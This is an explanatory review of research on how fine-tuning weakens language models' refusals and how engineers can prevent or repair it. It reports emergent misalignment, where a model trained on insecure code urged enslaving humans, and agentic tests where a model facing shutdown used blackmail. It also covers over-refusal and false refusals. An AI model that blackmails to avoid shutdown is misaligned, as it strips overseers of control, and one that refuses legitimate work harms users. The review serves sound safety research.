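Some models refuse more requests after training. In the multilingual study, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered fewer harmful requests after training in almost every language. It also answered fewer ordinary requests, so it may simply have become a worse model.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models broke safety rules less often than their counterparts. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.451). The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion weights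 but safer at 27 billion.

By contrast, *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which training on harmless examples weakened refusals across several families of open-weight models. The two findings are compatible because they come from different kinds of models. In experiments like Qi and colleagues', researchers train a model on a chosen set of examples and measure the effect. The developers of a published medical model may have added safety examples, or discarded versions that behaved badly, before anyone else could test it.

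Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, tested 100 models, including widely used medical and legal models and versions of open models adapted under controlled conditions. They used both general safety tests and tests written for the two fields. Fine-tuning often changed the results by large amounts, and the same model frequently improved on one test and got worse on another. One likely reason is that the tests reward different behavior. A medical model that readily discusses doses may do well on a test of safe medical practice and badly on SORRY-Bench, which counts some medical advice as a failure. Khan and colleagues conclude that a safety test of the base model is a poor guide to the safety of the fine-tuned one, which seems right whichever test one prefers.

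Seth and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their main score. It averages refusal rates over seven tests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. They therefore report separately how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming.

Even on a single test, results can vary when the same fine-tuning is repeated. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) produced 150 fine-tuned versions of two small models at the National Research Council of Canada. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the model from one run fulfilled 73% of SORRY-Bench's 440 requests and the model from another fulfilled 82%, a difference of about 40 requests.

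Random variation of this size doesn't explain the loss of refusals, because training on Alpaca and Dolly substantially raised harmfulness in every combination of model and data that Fraser and colleagues tried. The variation does cast doubt on conclusions drawn from smaller differences, such as that one set of training letters is safer than another because the resulting model scored five points better.

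Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), from the same institution, raise a more serious objection in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They argue that earlier studies chose their training settings more or less arbitrarily, whereas a company trains until the model does its job well. They trained adapters for four models, mostly on tasks where a program could check the answers, and tested each version with 1,840 unsafe requests. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two passes through the data, then fell. By the fifth pass, when accuracy was usually highest, the two 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as before training and a 4-billion-weight Qwen model was safer. Only the smallest model had become more harmful on average.

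This is hard to reconcile with the 44.8% that Guo and colleagues reported for an adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, which both teams tested. The teams used different data, settings and judges, and we can't tell from their results which of these caused the difference. Narrow tasks with checkable answers may do less damage than the open-ended instructions in Alpaca. That would be reassuring about the insurer's format training, but less so about training on old letters.

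Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read the answers and found that some of the measured harm was not real. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions had learned the format so thoroughly that they replied to unsafe requests with a single letter or word. The judge, Meta's Llama Guard, marked many of these replies as unsafe, even though a reply of "B" to a request for bomb-making instructions is useless but harmless. Reading a few dozen of the flagged answers would be enough to reveal the problem.

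Judges' ratings of fluent answers can also differ. On models trained with Alpaca, Llama Guard's ratings of harm did not match those of SORRY-Bench's judge, which measures only whether the model fulfilled the request. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, SORRY-Bench's judge rated two tuned models as having fulfilled a request for hate speech, although one answer was essentially harmless and the other was highly toxic.

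### Forgotten abilities

A model that replies "B" to everything has also lost the ability to hold a conversation. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or just forgetting. It can happen because the training loss measures only behaviour on the new examples.

The MMLU scores in the first table above show how much ability a model can lose. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, Llama's score fell from 68.6% to 28.0%, barely better than guessing. With an adapter, it fell only to 65.3%. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of ability after 100 examples as mild compared with the loss of refusals. That description fits Qwen, which lost fewer than five points, but somewhat understates the loss for Llama, which lost more than thirteen.

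Fine-tuning can also weaken a skill the model learned in an earlier round. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on a school science task, where it scored 90.9%. After they trained it on 100 Alpaca examples, its score on the science task fell to 77.4%. A company that trains its model in stages, say on policy wording in spring and on tone in autumn, should expect the second stage to undo some of the first.

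A model's refusals and abilities don't necessarily change together. The Llama model with the adapter trained on 5,000 examples scored about three points lower on MMLU but answered seven times as many harmful requests. Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent relation between ability and harmful answers in their six base models. In one, both increased, while in another, harmful answers increased as ability fell. An insurer therefore can't infer from good scores on policy questions that its assistant still refuses the requests it should.

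Fine-tuning can change other behavior too. For example, Thomson's scores for factuality and robustness fell while its legal scores rose. Researchers have studied changes like these much less than refusals, so it is hard to say how common they are.

### Narrow faults and broad misbehaviour

The training data discussed so far was harmless. When the data has a consistent fault, even a narrow one, a model can start to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

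*Training Large Language Models on Narrow Tasks Can Lead to Broad Misalignment* (2026) describes the best-known experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but when asked questions unrelated to programming, it also sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a small set of questions the researchers had selected, while the original GPT-4o never did. In a later model, the rate reached about 50%. Less pointed questions would probably produce lower rates.

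This differs from a loss of refusals, which leads a model to do harm when a user asks, because these models did harm without being asked. Gilbert + Tobin's *When fine-tuning can open a Pandora's box of AI risk*, a law firm's account of the research, describes two comparisons that support the distinction. Models trained on insecure code showed much more misalignment than jailbroken models, whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. Misalignment stayed low when the training requests gave an educational reason for wanting insecure code, so the purpose implied by the examples evidently mattered as well as the code.

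Few companies would deliberately train on insecure code, but a software company might do so by accident if it trained on its own old programs. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of faulty data that a careless company could overlook. They trained two small models on several sets of examples, gave each 520 harmful requests, and had a judge model score the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5.

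| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B, adapter | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, adapter | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Summaries of conversations | 1.10 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 2.15 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.31 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 2.92 |
| 100 maths problems | 1.10 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 3.42 |
| 100 Alpaca examples that most resemble harmful ones | 1.18 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
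| Risky financial advice | 4.71 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 3.78 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.46 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 3.86 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.89 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 3.98 |

Bad advice did nearly as much damage as openly harmful answers in most of these cases. A filter for violence or abuse could easily miss the bad advice because the text is polite and on topic. The scores measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, not how often it misbehaves unprompted.

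For the insurer, the equivalent would be a batch of letters that wrongly told customers they weren't covered. A few such letters among thousands of sound ones would probably be much less dangerous than the data in these experiments, where the fault ran through the whole set, but they might still do some harm. Fraser and colleagues cite work in which a small percentage of harmful examples in otherwise harmless data made a model less safe, and Kaplan's small model went wrong after training on medical advice that was only partly harmful. On the present evidence, a company with ordinary data should expect some loss of refusals, but it has much less reason to expect emergent misalignment unless the same fault recurs throughout its examples.

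### The first words of a refusal

Maths problems contain nothing about refusing, so it isn't obvious why training on them would make a model refuse less. One explanation is that safety training mainly taught the model to begin its answer with words like "I'm sorry, but" when a request looks harmful, and did little to the rest of the answer. A model writes one token at a time, and it usually continues a sentence the way similar sentences continued in its training. It will therefore usually refuse after that opening, and help after one like "Sure, here are".

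Ordinary training examples almost always open with direct help, so supervised fine-tuning makes such openings more likely. Once the model is even slightly more likely to open its response to a harmful request with direct help than with an apology, it completes the harmful answer as fluently as any other.

Guo and colleagues tested this on two versions of Llama that they had given extra refusal training, one with 256 examples and the other with 10,000. Both versions refused every harmful request at first. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the first answered 85.7% of harmful requests and the second answered 59.6%. When the researchers made each answer begin with "I'm sorry", without changing any weights, these shares fell to 34.9% and 2.1%. They concluded that the models still recognised harmful requests and had lost only the link between recognising them and refusing them.

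The first words clearly matter a great deal, but they don't explain everything, since the first version still answered a third of the requests after apologising. The effect of the apology also doesn't firmly show that the model still recognises harmful requests, because an answer that begins "I'm sorry" might turn into a refusal whatever the request was. Testing the same prefix on harmless requests would help to check this. Better evidence is that ten examples of refusals brought the share of harmful requests answered back to zero, and ten seem too few to teach a model from scratch what is harmful.

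The model processes text through a stack of layers, and they also estimated at each layer whether its first word was more likely to begin a refusal or a helpful answer. After the Alpaca training, the signal for refusal still grew through the later layers, but the signal for help rose earlier and ended higher. Copying the last layer's output from the original model into the tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This result isn't decisive, because a model converts its last layer's output directly into word probabilities, so copying that output would restore the original first word almost regardless of what had gone wrong.

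### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

Another explanation for the damage is that some harmless training examples have gradients similar to those of harmful ones, meaning that they push the model's weights in nearly the same direction, even though a reader would see no similarity. Earlier research that Fraser and colleagues cite found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to be the most damaging. This may be partly because instructions for making something dangerous are often numbered lists too.

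When training changes all of the weights, Springer and colleagues' results support the idea. In Llama, the 100 Alpaca examples that most resembled harmful ones raised the harm score to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for 100 random examples. In Qwen, the gap was smaller, at 3.68 compared with 2.92. With an adapter on Llama, the gap disappeared, and the random examples did very slightly more harm.

Resemblance to harmful examples seems to affect how much fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, but leaving out similar examples doesn't prevent the loss. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that least resembled harmful ones, and it then answered 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. When they measured resemblance a second way, the figure was 66.7%. A version of Llama with 10,000 examples of extra refusal training did worse with the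 second method's least similar examples than with random ones, answering 70.6% of harmful requests against 63.4%.

Fine-tuning also appears to do less damage when the answers are already familiar to the model. Fraser and colleagues had a small Llama model answer the questions in the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, then trained it on its own answers. The model's harmfulness rose far less than when it was trained on the answers supplied with the datasets, and it fell after one pass through the Dolly questions. This may be because, in supervised fine-tuning, there is little loss left to reduce when a model already gives a token a high probability, so the example hardly changes the weights.

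### The geometry of fine-tuning

Several studies suggest that a model's refusals depend on only a few of the directions in which its billions of weights can move. A random change would almost certainly move the weights very little in those directions. Springer and colleagues tried to explain why fine-tuning nevertheless keeps moving the weights in them.

Their argument has three steps. First, if training changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, the loss of safety is roughly

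Δu ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, a large table of numbers that records how much the model's safety-related answers change with movement in each direction. They change a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest.

Second, training on an unrelated task may well set off at right angles to the sensitive directions, in which case it does no damage at first. Third, training doesn't travel in a straight line. The slope of the loss differs at each new point, so the path bends. If it bends towards the sensitive directions, the distance it has moved along them, weighted by their sensitivity, grows with the square of the training time t. Early in training, and leaving out smaller terms, it is at least γt²/2, where γ measures how strongly the path bends. Putting this distance into the first formula gives

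Δu ≥ γ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time would then multiply the minimum damage by 16. That would explain why refusals sometimes appear to hold for a while and then collapse.

The mathematics follows from the assumptions, so the argument depends on whether real training meets them. Springer and colleagues confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. They also scored each finished model by how far it had moved along those directions. When training had changed all the weights, this score separated most of the dangerous data from the safe data. But they did not measure the bending, which is the original part of the theory, because doing so would take too much computing power. The score also failed to separate safe from dangerous data for LoRA adapters, which a company like the insurer would probably use.

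Two of their own results are exceptions to their claims that the damage is unavoidable and that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. The Llama adapters trained on conversation summaries and on maths problems both scored 1.10, against 1.11 before training. A difference this small doesn't show that the adapters made the model either safer or more harmful.

Guo and colleagues measured the same kind of matrix but explain the disruption of refusals differently. In their experiments, safety training made the model's refusals about a hundred times less sensitive to weight changes in most layers. Harmless training then raised that sensitivity by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer, compared with 1.2 for answers to science questions. They think this rise in the last layer disrupts refusals.

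The rise in sensitivity could just as well be a symptom of lost refusals as their cause. Guo and colleagues measured sensitivity by how much training on a refusal would change the model's weights. The weights would change very little if the model was already likely to refuse, and a lot if it had stopped refusing. The measure would therefore fall after safety training and rise after refusals were lost, whatever had caused the loss.

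The multilingual study suggests that the amount a model changes internally does not by itself explain how its behavior changes. Hawkins and colleagues found that training in other languages often changed a model's internal states less than training in English did, yet tended to shift its refusals more. The direction of the change must therefore matter, as both geometric accounts suppose. However, Seth and colleagues cite research that could not cleanly separate the changes that affect safety from those that affect ability. If that holds generally, there may be no small set of directions that a company could protect while training freely in the rest.

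### A shift of persona

The persona account better explains why training on insecure code should lead a model to recommend enslaving humans. The other accounts don't explain this very well. A model learns to write by predicting the work of many kinds of people, and it can imitate most of them. When all of its new examples contain bad medical advice, it can lower its loss either by learning a narrow rule about medicine or by becoming more like a careless or malicious adviser in general. If the second change requires a smaller adjustment, training will tend to produce it first, and the model will then act like that adviser on other subjects.

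Springer and colleagues describe earlier research that looked for such a change directly, using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features. It found features corresponding to personas that shifted when a model became misaligned. The comparison with educational requests fits this account well, because a teacher who supplies insecure code for a lesson is a different sort of person from a programmer who slips the same code into a customer's software.

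The persona account has more trouble explaining damage from harmless data, because a set of maths problems contains no bad character for the model to imitate. Such data might make a model more like an assistant who always complies, which would be close to Qi and colleagues' suggestion that helpfulness and safety conflict. But harmless and harmful data may cause damage for different reasons. In Springer and colleagues' experiments with Llama adapters, none of the harmless sets raised the harm score above 1.31, while bad medical advice raised it to 2.46 and risky financial advice to 4.71. In Qwen, however, 100 maths problems did almost as much damage as the bad advice.

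If the persona account is right, checking the insurer's old letters for errors wouldn't be enough. Training on letters that were accurate but routinely dismissive could make the assistant dismissive on matters the letters never mentioned. No experiment described here tested a fault this mild, but the insurer could check for it by asking the tuned assistant about things other than claims and having a person read the replies.

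## How can fine-tuning leave the rest of a model's behaviour intact?

Engineers can protect a model's other behaviour by choosing the training examples carefully, adjusting the loss that training minimises, limiting which weights training can change, or repairing the finished model. Anyone who can upload examples can use the first method, but the others require control of the training process or the weights. Most of these methods limit how much the model changes, so they often reduce the improvement the company wanted.

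### Choosing the examples

The easiest precaution is to read the examples before training on them. The insurer would remove letters that misstate cover, offer opinions on liability or contain personal details. It should also look for patterns across the whole set, because past decisions can share a bias that can't be seen in any single letter. Seth and colleagues describe a credit-risk assistant trained on 1,035 loan decisions. When asked hostile questions about fair lending, it used protected characteristics such as sex or religion to justify 66.7% of its answers before training and 95.8% afterwards. Refusals on a general safety test fell by only four points.

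Screening out bad examples can't prevent the loss of refusals, because sound examples cause it too. A company can also add examples of the behaviour it wants to keep, a method that *Antibody* (2026) lists as SafeInstr. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) reports a test of this method on three models. The conditions were worse than the insurer's, because the training data included deliberately harmful examples. Adding safety examples cut the average harmfulness score from 19.0 to 7.5, and task accuracy stayed about the same (53.8% against 52.7%). Another defence, LDIFS, reduced the harmfulness score further, to 5.4, but accuracy dropped to 38.9%.

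The insurer should add ordinary questions in legal-sounding language along with the refusals. Otherwise the assistant may learn to decline anything that mentions a court.

Engineers can protect general abilities in the same way, by mixing in general examples, which is called replay. Choosing the task examples themselves more carefully may work better. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, start with a large pool of possible training examples, a small set that shows the target task done well, and a reference set of prompts on which the model should keep answering as before. Nobody has to write answers for the reference set, because the base model supplies them. The method then has four steps:

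1. For each example in the pool, calculate its gradient, the direction in which it would push the weights.
2. Use the reference prompts to estimate F, the table of sensitivities that also appears in Springer and colleagues' theory.
3. Find the small change in weights, Δθ, that would most improve the target task while keeping the predicted drift, ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, within a budget ρ.
4. Pick examples one at a time so that their combined push comes as close as possible to that change, then train on them in the usual way.

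When the limits on drift and on the size of the change both apply, the answer to step 3 points in the direction

Δθ ∝ −(F + αI)⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the loss on the target task, I is the identity matrix, and α depends on the budget. In effect, the method divides the push in each direction by that direction's sensitivity plus α. If α is 1, a direction with sensitivity 9 keeps a tenth of its push, and a direction with sensitivity 0 keeps all of it.

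In one experiment, Jung and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B, an open-weight model, on a quarter of a pool of 2,000 medical exam questions. They wanted to raise its score on another medical exam, MedQA, without lowering its scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, or BBQ, which tests for social bias. The changes below are in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| How they chose the examples | MedQA | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
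|---|---|---|---|
| At random | +3.3 | −6.9 | −2.6 |
| By similar wording to the target task (DSIR) | +3.9 | −8.3 | −0.4 |
| By similar gradient to the target task (LESS) | +2.1 | −6.2 | +1.4 |
| For variety (Prismatic Synthesis) | +2.7 | −8.0 | −7.1 |
| SAFE-DRIFT | +1.5 | −3.8 | +0.7 |

SAFE-DRIFT roughly halved the drop in TruthfulQA score, but it gave the smallest gain on the exam the model was being trained for. The BBQ results varied too much between runs to rank the methods. A hospital might reasonably prefer random selection if it could restore truthfulness some other way.

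The trade-off was steep because 77% of the candidate examples helped the target task partly by pushing in sensitive directions. In another experiment, on emotional-support conversations, 8% did, and every selection method also improved the model's scores in maths and general knowledge. A company can calculate this share before training to estimate how much conflict to expect.

Jung and colleagues also compared their method, SAFE-DRIFT, with replay on a coding task. It achieved a larger gain with less drift than replay mixtures containing 10% or 20% reference examples. However, SAFE-DRIFT protects only the behaviour that the reference set covers. If an insurer left requests for legal advice out of the set, it would have no reason to expect its assistant to keep declining them.

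### A penalty for moving away from the base model

Instead of choosing examples that happen to cause little drift, engineers can make drift part of the loss:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + β × average over x of KL(p_base(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x))

L_task is the ordinary supervised loss on the company's examples. Each x is a general prompt from outside the task, p_base gives the probabilities of the base model's possible replies to it, and p_θ gives those of the model in training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

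KL = Σ_y p_base(y|x) log[p_base(y|x) / p_θ(y|x)]

It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and the number β sets how much disagreement counts.

Suppose that on one risky request the base model starts with an apology 90% of the time and with direct help 10% of the time. If training shifts this to 60% and 40%, the divergence for that opening is 0.23. If training shifts it to 10% and 90%, the divergence is 1.76. Suppose also that the shift to 60% and 40% would lower the task loss by 0.1. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, the penalty for that shift is 0.023, so the total loss falls and training will tend to make the shift. With β at 1, the penalty is 0.23, which exceeds the benefit.

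If β is too small, the result is almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning, and if it is too large, the model stays so close to the base model that it hardly learns the task. When Jung and colleagues added a penalty of this kind to two of the other selection methods, it reduced drift but generally lowered accuracy on the target task. No single value of β suits every case, so engineers have to train with several and test each result.

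The choice of general prompts matters as much as β. The penalty is averaged over these prompts, so five risky requests among 5,000 questions about recipes and travel would barely affect it. The penalty also preserves the base model's behaviour on these prompts, including its faults.

By a standard inequality, which Jung and colleagues use to interpret their drift budget, if the divergence over whole replies averages K, the probability of any chosen kind of unwanted reply rises by at most √(K/2) on average. A K of 0.02 therefore allows a rise of up to ten percentage points, and guaranteeing a rise of at most one point requires a K of no more than 0.0002. The real rise may be well below the limit, but a divergence that looks tiny isn't necessarily safe.

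Engineers can also concentrate the penalty on the tokens that matter most. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes ConstrainedSFT, which limits how much fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of a reply. That would make sense if fine-tuning weakens refusals mainly by changing how replies begin.

### Limits on which weights can move

LoRA restricts how complicated a change can be, but it doesn't stop the change from affecting refusals. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restrict the direction of the change instead. They give the base model harmful requests that it correctly refuses, and record the inputs to a particular weight matrix in each layer. They then find the directions these inputs hardly use, and let each matrix change only in those directions during training. If X holds the recorded inputs and ΔW is the change to the matrix,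 the aim is ΔW·X ≈ 0, so that the matrix gives nearly the same output for those requests as before.

In a toy case with two weights, a refused request might produce the input (1, 0), and ordinary training might change the weights by (0.3, 0.5). The method discards the 0.3 and keeps the 0.5, so the output for the refused request doesn't change. For a policy question with the input (0.8, 0.6), the output moves by 0.30 instead of the 0.54 that ordinary training would produce. The more a company's task resembles the requests it wants refused, the less the model learns with this method.

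Peng and colleagues argue that restricting these matrices isn't enough, because a layer's output also depends on its input from earlier parts of the model. They therefore use a sparse autoencoder to find internal features associated with refusing, and add a penalty for changing them. They report that, on four models, their method had the lowest harmfulness scores of those they compared, with little loss of accuracy.

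This would be a lot of work for the insurer. Peng and colleagues trained their autoencoder on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the base model refused. The restriction also preserves the model's behaviour only on requests that resemble the recorded ones, so the insurer would have to include its own requests for legal advice among them.

### Repairs after training

Sometimes a company discovers the damage only after training, or buys a model that somebody else fine-tuned. It can then try to repair the weights directly. The simplest method, task arithmetic, takes the difference between a version of the base model with extra safety training and the base model itself, and adds some of it to the damaged model:

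θ_repaired = θ_tuned + α(θ_safer − θ_base)

Seth and colleagues tried this on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, which they had trained on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. HarmBench and AdvBench are collections of harmful requests, and the last column shows accuracy on a medical exam. All figures are percentages.

| Model | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Medical exam |
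|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 87.0 | 96.0 | 52.5 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.5 | 81.5 | 50.6 |
| Task arithmetic, α = 0.2 | 72.0 | 86.5 | 50.0 |
| RESTA, a variant of it | 60.0 | 76.5 | 46.5 |
| SafeMerge, which adjusts selected layers | 72.0 | 92.0 | 53.1 |

The best repairs recovered about half of the lost HarmBench refusals in under five seconds, not counting the time needed to train the safer version. The strength of the repair matters a great deal. When Seth and colleagues applied task arithmetic at full strength in a separate run, refusals fell to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%.

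Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, make a narrower repair that needs no extra safety training. They average the base model's internal activity over harmful requests and again over harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. This gives a refusal direction, r. They then run harmful requests through the fine-tuned model to find the few directions in which a chosen layer is most active, and use Π to stand for keeping only those. They edit two weight matrices in that layer as follows:

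W′ = W + αrrᵀΠW

The edit changes a matrix's output from h to h + α(rᵀΠh)r. This strengthens the refusal signal in proportion to how much of it is already present in the activity typical of harmful requests. Ordinary requests should produce little of this signal, so the output for them should change very little. The formula also suggests that the edit would fail if fine-tuning had removed the signal completely, because there would be nothing to amplify.

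Results varied widely between models. A finance version of Google's Gemma 2 complied with 71.8% of unsafe financial requests before the repair and 7.0% after it. For a medical version of Llama 2, the rate fell from 28.8% to 11.6%, with no change on two medical tests. For a finance version of Llama 2, it fell only from 8.5% to 7.1%. The Gemma finance model improved the most, but it also lost five points on a reading test, and its refusal rate on 1,000 harmless requests rose by 1.3 points.

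Those harmless requests came from Alpaca, so most of them probably didn't sound alarming. A test full of legal-sounding questions would be harder. Even on this easy test, Chhabra and colleagues found that SafeMerge raised false refusals by 11 to 19 points. Seth and colleagues' medical comparison has no column for false refusals, so SafeMerge may have raised them there too, despite its good result.

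A company with several fine-tuned versions of one base model could make a single repair for all of them. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) describes such a repair, a small adapter that engineers can attach or remove. On eight derivatives of a small Llama model, including some that their makers had deliberately made less safe, the adapter recovered about 55% of the average loss across four kinds of test. That average makes the repair look better than it was, because the adapter more than made up for the loss of safety but did little for general ability, which had fallen furthest, by 9.5 points.

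In the Qwen derivatives tested, the main problem was excessive refusal, and the repair involved sharper trade-offs. A company should find out what its fine-tuning has damaged before it applies a patch to restore lost refusals.

### A defence that did worse than none

*Vaccine* (2024) is one of the best-known defences against fine-tuning on harmful data, and later methods such as T-Vaccine build on it. The method slightly disturbs a model's internal representations during safety training so that the model learns to refuse despite such disturbances. *Vaccine* reports that this greatly reduced harmful answers after fine-tuning on harmful data, with a negligible loss of performance.

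*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, compares this method with plain fine-tuning on harmless data. Before fine-tuning, 4.5% of harmful requests succeeded.

| Method | Medical data | Finance data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 14 | 81 |
| Vaccine | 99 | 94 |
| SAP | 21.5 | 73.5 |
| EWC | 9.5 | 78.5 |
| RepNoise | 10.0 | 88.5 |
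| The new method, SAFT with RepAnchor | 4.0 | 2.0 |

If a hospital had chosen Vaccine for its reputation, its model would have complied with almost every harmful request, compared with one in seven without any defence. According to *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, this happens because Vaccine takes the direction of its disturbances from the training loss. When the data contains no harmful examples, those disturbances push the model towards harmful behaviour. SAP has a similar problem because it depends on a detector trained on harmful examples, and harmless data never triggers that detector.

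Vaccine's designers also meant it for the model maker's safety training, before any customer adds data. The comparison seems to have used it during the later fine-tuning, which may partly explain the failure. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* compared methods on data that did include harmful examples. There, Vaccine lowered the average harmfulness score from 19.0 to 12.8 but also reduced accuracy from 52.7% to 46.4%.

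Seth and colleagues obtained good results with a defence they label "SafeGrad/Vaccine". After training on legal data, for instance, the model with this defence refused 93.6% of harmful requests, against 51.9% with plain fine-tuning. The defence combines two published methods, and SafeGrad may be the one responsible for the improvement. Seven other published defences in the study barely beat plain fine-tuning.

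Defences are tested on particular models, data and stages of training, and the results may not carry over to a company's own case. New methods also tend to do best in comparisons run by their inventors, as SAFT did. SAFT resembles the KL penalty above, but at each step it also searches for a small disturbance that would move the model far from a frozen copy of the original, and trains the model to stay close despite it. A company that wants to try SAFT or any other defence should run plain fine-tuning on the same data as a control, then test both models for harmful answers, false refusals and performance on the task.

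### Teaching reasons as well as answers

Even when training on safety examples improves a model's behaviour on a test, its behaviour may not improve much elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic, using tests in which a model works as an agent in a fictional company and can reach its goal by unethical means. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of trials across three such tests.

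Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. They then generated new answers using instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its ethical reasons, and trained the model on those answers without the instructions. This lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

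Training on 3 million tokens of quite different examples worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. The assistant had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

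Training on advice also carried over better to a separate automated audit, which tested for misbehaviour in a wide range of other situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall misbehaviour score, while training on test-like cases had not reduced misbehaviour there. A likely reason is that a model can learn to act correctly in such cases from a narrow rule, such as never using an affair as leverage, which doesn't help when the temptation is to falsify a report. Advice on many kinds of dilemma is harder to imitate with one narrow rule, and the explanations show what the right choices have in common. Kutasov and colleagues offer a similar explanation but acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their methods work.

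Training on cases like those in the test also makes a low score weak evidence about the rest of the model's behaviour, because the score mostly shows that the model has learned those cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the synthetic dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on the dilemmas.

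Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. With a large set of these, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. These results suggest that alignment training can improve behaviour in situations very different from its training examples.

Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic seven months later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues picked out the methods that carried over best, and even in their experiments the obvious approach failed. A company that writes a few hundred examples of good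 behaviour is more likely to see poor generalization than to match their best results.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), in which Claude trained models to correct ten kinds of failure. The training improved scores on the target benchmarks for all ten without reducing the models' abilities, but training on cases similar to those in the tests can produce such gains.

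Based on this work, the insurer should never train on the 60 requests for legal advice that it uses as a test, or on close copies of them. Its training replies should also give reasons, such as "I can't say whether you'd win, because I haven't seen the other side's evidence and you might rely on my guess." It could then check whether the training generalises by testing the model on a kind of request left out of training, such as requests for medical advice about an injury claim.

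### Small updates that add up

Suppose the insurer trains the assistant every month on that month's best letters, each time starting from the previous month's version. Every update passes its tests, but after a year the assistant is much worse at declining requests than the original model.

This can happen because, in the drift formula, drift grows with the square of the movement in the weights. Two equal moves in the same direction cause four times as much drift as one, and twelve cause 144 times as much. If one update has a divergence of 0.0002, the inequality above limits the rise in unwanted replies to one percentage point. For twelve such updates in the same direction, the limit is 12 points. If they pushed in unrelated directions, the limit would be about 3.5 points, and some updates might cancel each other out. But monthly batches of similar letters probably push in similar directions,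 since nearly all the letters show an assistant opening its reply with direct help.

The loss of a behaviour can also speed up over successive updates. If each update divided the odds of a refusal by about 2.7, a model that starts by refusing 98% of the time would refuse 95%, 88%, 73%, 50% and 27% of the time after successive updates. The first update lowers the refusal rate by three points, which looks harmless, but the fourth lowers it by 23.

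These are illustrations, and there is little direct evidence on long series of updates. Guo and colleagues tested training in stages over only two rounds. Seth and colleagues say they don't know whether repairs survive repeated fine-tuning, and Jung and colleagues leave cumulative drift over many updates to future work.

The insurer should at least compare every version with both the original base model and the previous version. If it uses a KL penalty, p_base should remain the original model. Otherwise the penalty limits only the drift within each month's training, and the total drift can keep growing.

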